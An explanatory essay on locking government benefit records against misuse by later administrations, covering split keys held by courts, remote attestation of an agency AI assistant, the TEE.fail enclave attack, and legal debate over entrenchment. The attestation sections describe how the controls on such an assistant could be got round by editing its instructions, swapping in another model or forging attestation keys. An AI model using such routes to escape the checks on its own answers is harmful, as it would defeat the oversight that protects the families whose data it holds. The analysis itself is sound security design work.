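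A judge cannot approve thousands of lookups a day, so the court would run a server that answers automatically within limits. If it decrypts at most 20,000 records a day, new leadership would need at least 100 days to read the status of all 2 million households. The server would also keep its own count of lookups outside the agency, and a sudden rise would give the court a reason to stop answering them.

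The court loses control of a record once the agency decrypts it, because an administrator can save a readable copy. After a year of ordinary casework, the agency could have built up an unencrypted copy of much of the field without anyone exceeding the limit.

### Releasing the key only to approved software

Remote attestation is meant to close this gap. The holders would send their partial results only to a machine that proves it is running software they have approved, and that software would answer the caseworker's question and delete the record. For the invented agency's AI assistant, the procedure could work like this:

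1. The agency gives the outside holders the model's weights, its standing instructions, its list of tools and the code that limits its answers. They examine the package and record its fingerprint, a hash like those that protect a log.
2. The assistant starts in an enclave, a sealed part of the processor whose memory the machine's administrator cannot read. The processor computes the fingerprint of what it has loaded.
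3. The court's server sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old proof. The processor signs this number and the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If they match, it encrypts its partial result so that only the enclave can read it.
5. The assistant reads the file inside the enclave and returns only the permitted answer, such as "the household qualifies".

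If an administrator adds a tool that searches by immigration status, the fingerprint changes and the court's server stops responding. A successor who also controls the data centre can still switch the assistant off, but cannot quietly change what it does. The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects the answers, including the standing instructions. Otherwise the agency could edit those instructions and change the assistant's behaviour without changing the fingerprint.

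Companies already sell AI services on this principle. In November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models in sealed hardware and uses remote attestation when a user's device connects. The service protects users' own data from Google, which runs the machines. In a benefits agency, the data belongs to other people, and the system may have to guard against the official who asks the questions. Sealed hardware alone would not help, because that official could ask the approved assistant and get an answer.

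The outside holders therefore have to decide which answers the software may give. They cannot tell what the model will answer by inspecting its billions of weights, so they would have to rely on limits in the ordinary code around it, which could allow only certain kinds of reply about the sealed field. Even then, every security patch or new model version changes the fingerprint and needs a new approval. If updates arrive every week, a small ombudsman's office may start to approve them without checking them.

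Hardware is another weakness. EdalatNejad and colleagues cite successful attacks on enclaves and do not claim that the fastest version of Janus would protect fingerprints long term. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, connected between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including attestation keys, which would let an attacker forge the proof in step 3. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is hard for a criminal on the internet to get but which a government running the data centre already has. The outside holders would be safer if they controlled the building housing the servers.

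### What an agency still has to know

A benefits agency must be able to read some information, such as people's incomes if payments depend on them and account details if it pays by bank transfer. The agency could have one office assess income under a case number and another hold names and send payments. This limits what a curious employee can see, but it restrains a later administration only if the office holding names is outside that administration's control, as the state custodians were in the dispute over food-aid records.

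Outside key holders can also come under pressure. If a court's refusal to decrypt halted ordinary payments, the new leadership could blame the judges. The agency should therefore use outside keys only for data it doesn't need for daily payments, such as immigration status kept for audits and appeals.

A successor may not need to threaten anyone, because a share that belongs to an office passes to whoever runs the office next. In the 2-of-3 example, new leadership already has the agency's share and needs only to appoint a friendly ombudsman. Choosing holders who serve different terms and are appointed by different bodies would slow this down, and a holder abroad would be even harder to replace. The ICRC can place a share with its headquarters in Switzerland and invoke immunity from subpoenas. A domestic court is subject to its own country's laws, so parliament could order it to give up its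 share.

A holder facing such an order could destroy its share. If the court and the ombudsman both did so, no one could ever read the field again, including a later government that wanted it for legitimate appeals. Knabenhans lists safe shutdown among the requirements for the newer aid system, because the people who pose a threat may change suddenly. A pensions agency can't shut down and leave as aid workers can, because it has to make payments the next month.

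### Past data and future data

Encryption and split keys protect data people have already handed over, but they cannot stop a successor from ordering a new version of the system that stores later answers in readable form. Similarly, a government using DP-3T could release an app that uploads every encounter, though the only encounters it could learn about from before the update would be those that phones had not yet deleted.

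Suppose the invented agency has sealed immigration status for its 2 million households, and the new leadership cannot persuade a second holder to help. The leadership instead adds the question to the renewal form and stores the answers unencrypted. If every household renews once a year and renewals are spread evenly, the agency collects about 167,000 answers in the first month and 500,000 in the first three. After a year, it has asked everyone still enrolled.

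Families would at least see the question, as they would if the agency had deleted their old answers. The Dutch population register, by contrast, already held the entry the occupiers wanted. But protection for future data depends on people being able to refuse, and a family that relies on food aid may not be able to.

Past data needs long-term protection because a successor can copy the encrypted files and wait for a flaw in the encryption, a stolen share or a more powerful computer. The ICRC wanted fingerprints to remain safe for at least 20 to 30 years, so EdalatNejad and colleagues chose encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Regularly replacing the shares helps against thieves who steal them one at a time, provided the holders delete the old ones, but it cannot help once somebody has a readable copy.

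Some kinds of data also stay useful longer than others. An old address loses its value when the family moves, but a birthplace or fingerprint remains useful. An agency that can seal only a few fields should therefore start with those that never change. People who left the programme before the new form arrived would gain the most, because they would have no renewal at which the agency could ask for the data again.

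## Should one government be able to lock in limits on the next?

The designers of the aid systems worried mainly about armed groups, and few people would object to keeping a list of recipients from a militia. An elected government has a better claim to the records. If voters in the hypothetical case chose the new leadership partly because it promised more deportations, a court that refuses to decrypt immigration status is obstructing a policy that a majority supports.

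The democratic objection to such locks has three premises:

1. An elected government may change its predecessors' policies, including their rules on the use of government records.
2. A technical lock can prevent that change even if the new government has the votes for it.
3. A limit that no vote can remove is illegitimate, even if it protects something valuable such as privacy.

If all three claims are true, no government should build these locks into a benefit system. Whether a later vote can remove a lock depends partly on how it is engineered. The claim that such limits are illegitimate resembles an old rule of constitutional law.

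### The rule against binding later legislatures

A legislature entrenches a law when it makes the law binding on later legislatures. For example, a statute might forbid the benefits agency to use its records for immigration enforcement, and add that only a two-thirds majority may repeal the ban. The two-thirds requirement must also apply to repealing the clause that creates it. Otherwise a simple majority could repeal that clause first and then the ban.

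Under the traditional rule, the two-thirds clause has no effect. The English jurist William Blackstone reasoned that every parliament has equal authority, so an earlier one cannot bind a later one. The US Supreme Court applied the rule in 1879 to an Ohio law that had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat. McGinnis and Rappaport, quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), add that a statute binding later legislatures would work like a constitutional amendment, which the US Constitution allows only through its own, harder procedure.

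In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue that courts and scholars should abandon the rule that one legislature cannot bind the next. They say an entrenched statute is weaker than a constitutional amendment, because it cannot override constitutional rights and an amendment can overturn it. They also see value in commitment, since lenders may charge a government less interest if its successors cannot easily repudiate the debt. Similarly, families may be more willing to answer an agency's questions if later governments cannot easily remove limits on how the answers are used. Legislatures already limit their successors when they sell land or close a department.

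*Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) is one of several replies to Posner and Vermeule. Defenders of the traditional rule argue that the Constitution's text, history and structure together forbid entrenchment. In practice, entrenchment could also let a party with 51 per cent of the seats pass a law that a later party with 60 per cent could not repeal. Posner and Vermeule answer that a reckless majority can already do lasting harm by ordinary means, which is true but a weak reason to give it another way to do so. Gilbert (2019) writes in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* that entrenchment helps people rely on the law but frustrates majorities, and that scholars have made little progress in resolving this tension.

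### Whether code is different

Posner and Vermeule compare two ways a legislature could keep bicycles out of a park. It could pass a ban that only two-thirds of a later legislature can repeal, or it could replace the smooth paths with gravel. A later majority that wants cyclists back may lack the votes to repeal the ban, or may be unwilling to pay for repaving. The law permits the gravel but not the entrenched ban, even though both obstruct the same majority.

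In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) find that courts and scholars throughout American law condemn formal rules that block change but mostly ignore political methods with the same effect. President Roosevelt, for instance, designed Social Security to give millions of people a reason to defend it, so that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. American law would therefore probably tolerate a technical lock more readily than an unrepealable privacy statute.

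Like gravel, code can't be removed by a vote alone. Repealing a privacy law, for example, does not decrypt a file. But a government can pave over gravel if it spends enough, while no amount of money can recover a securely deleted key. Code can also escape the debate that a statute gets, because legislators have to vote for a statute, while an agency's engineers and a vendor might settle the design of a lock during procurement without any elected official noticing.

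How far a lock restricts democracy depends on who can open it.

| Lock on existing records | What new leadership needs to get past it | Can the legislature open it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's trained refusal | Another model, or direct access to the database | Yes, but ministers can also get past it without a law |
| A key shared with a domestic court | The court's cooperation | Yes, by ordering the court to cooperate |
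| A key share held abroad | The foreign holder's consent | No |
| Deletion of the field | New answers from every household | No |

A key shared with a domestic court restrains ministers but leaves the final decision to the legislature, so the objection to binding a later government has little force against it. Even deleting data constrains a later government less than an entrenched statute would, since parliament can still change the policy and ask for the information again on next year's form. An objector could fairly answer that this freedom helps little if the people the government wants to find have left the programme or will not answer. For those people, deletion does defeat the policy, as its designers intended.

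### When reuse helps people

Some later uses of benefit data are clearly good. A fraud investigator may need to compare account details across cases to uncover a scheme that nobody imagined when the agency designed its forms, such as one gang collecting hundreds of families' payments in a few bank accounts. A health department facing an outbreak may need to reach everyone with a certain condition within days, and the benefits office may have the only current addresses.

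The best-documented example is emPOWER, a US programme that uses claims from Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled people, to find those who depend on electrical medical equipment at home. Medicare collects the claims to pay for treatment and equipment. In a 2013 pilot in New Orleans, HHS identified 611 people whose claims showed they used breathing equipment. When an ice storm threatened the city the following January, officials phoned dialysis patients to tell them to get treated early because clinics would close, and phoned people on breathing machines to tell them where to find help if the power failed. *U.S. mines personal health data to find those at risk in emergencies*, in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, described the calls as "part Big Brother, part benevolent parent".

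By November 2024, officials had used the programme's restricted data in more than 315 events, according to HHS. During blizzards in Goshen County, Wyoming, they combined it with information from electricity companies and made about 25 wellness checks. After Hurricane Helene, Jackson County in North Carolina used it to reach residents who depended on oxygen in a badly hit small town. HHS does not estimate how many lives the data saved, but visiting someone whose oxygen machine has lost power is an obvious benefit, and a lock that made such visits impossible would be hard to defend.

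The programme's public map and voice-activated AI tool provide only de-identified figures. To get a list of individuals, a state or territorial health authority must have legal authority and submit a request during an incident. HHS reviews the request and releases the minimum information necessary. This is a sensible procedure, but the reviewers work for the department whose leaders had Medicaid data sent to ICE in 2025.

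### Promises, rights and deletion

Supporters of locks reply that people gave their data in return for a promise about how it would be used. That promise matters most when people had little choice, as with food aid, or took a risk, as immigrants did when they filed tax returns under the IRS's assurances. This argument supports a lock on data people have already given, but not on data a later government openly collects for a new purpose.

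Promises also have legal limits. New York City told applicants for its municipal identity card, which it offers regardless of immigration status, that it would keep their documents confidential as far as the law allowed. In *Matter of Castorina v de Blasio* (Minardo, 2017), a state judge held that the city could not promise more confidentiality than the state's freedom-of-information law permits. Officials who want to promise more need either new legislation or a system that leaves them nothing to disclose.

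Another reply is that some rights are supposed to outlast majorities. Posner and Vermeule point out that if the current majority had a general right to rule as it likes, binding constitutions would be illegitimate too. Versteeg and Zackin, who studied democratic national and state constitutions, dispute the common view that entrenching broad principles is a central purpose of constitutions. Even if privacy deserves such protection, an agency's software team has no mandate to grant it. The argument is stronger in the European Union, where a lock could enforce a purpose limitation that no national parliament can repeal alone. In the United States, an agency can add a routine use by publishing a notice, so the same lock would create a limit that is not in the law.

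Governments routinely put data beyond their successors' reach by deleting it, which is the simplest answer to the claim that they may not do so. Britain's coalition government came to power in 2010 promising to scrap its predecessor's identity cards. The UK Parliament's *Identity Documents Act 2010* (2010) gave ministers two months to destroy everything in the National Identity Register. The UK government's *ID card database destroyed* reports that contractors wiped and shredded about 500 hard drives and 100 backup tapes with the details of 15,000 cardholders. A later parliament could bring back identity cards, but it would have to collect the fingerprints again.

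New York built deletion into its card programme from the start. Its 2014 law required the city to destroy the copies of applicants' documents by the end of 2016 unless the agency in charge decided it needed them. The agency decided not to keep them on 7 December 2016, a month after Trump's first election victory. Two Republican state legislators had already sued to stop the destruction. At the hearing, a police union leader testified that old addresses and family details in the documents could help officers find suspects. The police department's intelligence chief thought keeping them was the greater security risk, because hackers could break into any network.

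Minardo dismissed the case in April 2017, mainly because the legislators had suffered no injury that entitled them to sue. He also said the freedom-of-information law covers access to records and does not require the city to keep them. The lawsuit had still delayed the destruction past the deadline, and the judge left a stay in place until 17 April to allow an appeal, according to the Associated Press (2017). The city planned to keep the application forms and photographs, so the deletion would have removed foreign passports and birth certificates but left the list of cardholders.

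### A lock that opens by public steps

Between an open database and a deleted one, a legislature could require a lock that opens only after a public procedure. Suppose the invented agency again needs the help of a court or an ombudsman to read immigration status, and both answer routine eligibility requests automatically. For any new use, the law sets these steps:

1. **Statute.** The legislature passes a law naming the new purpose, the fields, the recipients and an end date.
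2. **Notice.** The agency publishes the change and writes to every affected household.
3. **Waiting period.** Six months pass, so that people can challenge the law in court.
4. **Approval.** An outside key holder checks that the earlier steps took place and decrypts only what the statute covers.

The official's original request now fails because the outside holders have no statute to check, and replacing the agency's staff or its model doesn't change that. To get the list, the leadership has to introduce a bill. If the bill spends four months in parliament, the letters take one month to send and the waiting period lasts six months, the leadership would get the data after 11 months.

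This answers much of the democratic objection, since a majority can still have its policy by voting for it openly. But the letters would frighten some families into leaving the programme, including families with citizen children who qualify for help. Those who stayed would have to keep their addresses up to date to receive benefits, so the delay would not make the list much less accurate.

The key holder's role is the most contentious part. Letting the ombudsman refuse because the new policy is cruel would give an unelected official a veto over parliament. If the ombudsman may check only the procedure, the lock will open for a cruel policy that parliament has properly approved. The narrower role is easier to justify in a democracy, with courts deciding whether the statute violates anyone's rights.

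An eleven-month wait would be too long in a flood, so emergencies need a separate route that the legislature defines in advance. A health authority could ask for the addresses of households with powered medical equipment in the flooded district, get an answer within hours and lose access after a week. The agency would publish the request afterwards. This route should never release immigration status, because rescuers don't need it and a later government could otherwise declare an emergency to get it. Fraud checks could run inside the sealed system and return only the numbers of cases that need a closer look.

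### When the successor controls the legislature

This design is weak because the steps are set only by statute. A government with a reliable majority can pass one act that authorises the new use, abolishes the waiting period and orders the court to cooperate. The US Congress weakened census secrecy in a similar way in 1942. Requiring a two-thirds vote to change the steps would conflict with the traditional rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors, unless the requirement were part of the constitution.

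A legislature can also replace the key holder. Hungary's parliament elected András Jóri data protection supervisor for a six-year term in 2008, by a qualified majority according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*. Hungarian law allowed his early removal only on grounds such as long incapacity or a criminal conviction. None of these grounds applied, but parliament abolished his office from January 2012 and created a new authority under someone else. Posner and Vermeule had imagined almost the same manoeuvre, with a legislature getting around a ban on bicycles in a park by closing the park and reopening it as a "recreational area".

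The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-288/12 Commission v Hungary* (2014) found that Hungary had broken EU law. The judges reasoned that even the threat of early dismissal can weaken an authority, because it may lead to "prior compliance" with politicians. But the ruling came more than two years after Jóri lost his post, when less than six months of his original term remained. With the same delay in the invented case, a new ombudsman could have helped the agency decrypt all 2 million records before the ruling.

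An American president may not need the legislature to replace a key holder. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, despite a statute protecting them. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent upholding such protections, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The same day, the court left a central bank governor in her post for now, on the narrow ground that the government had not given her a proper chance to respond. An ombudsman inside the executive branch would probably have no more protection than the trade commissioners. A president who installed a compliant ombudsman would not need the court. Federal judges or state governments would be safer key holders because the president cannot dismiss them.

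If a successor controls the legislature, the public steps mainly provide a warning, perhaps a few weeks ahead. Only deletion and a key share held abroad would still work, and these are also the limits most open to the democratic objection. Deletion is easier to defend, because an elected legislature can order it openly and no foreign body gains a say over the country's records. But it also binds successors with good intentions, such as a government that wants to compensate families the agency wrongly refused because of their immigration status.
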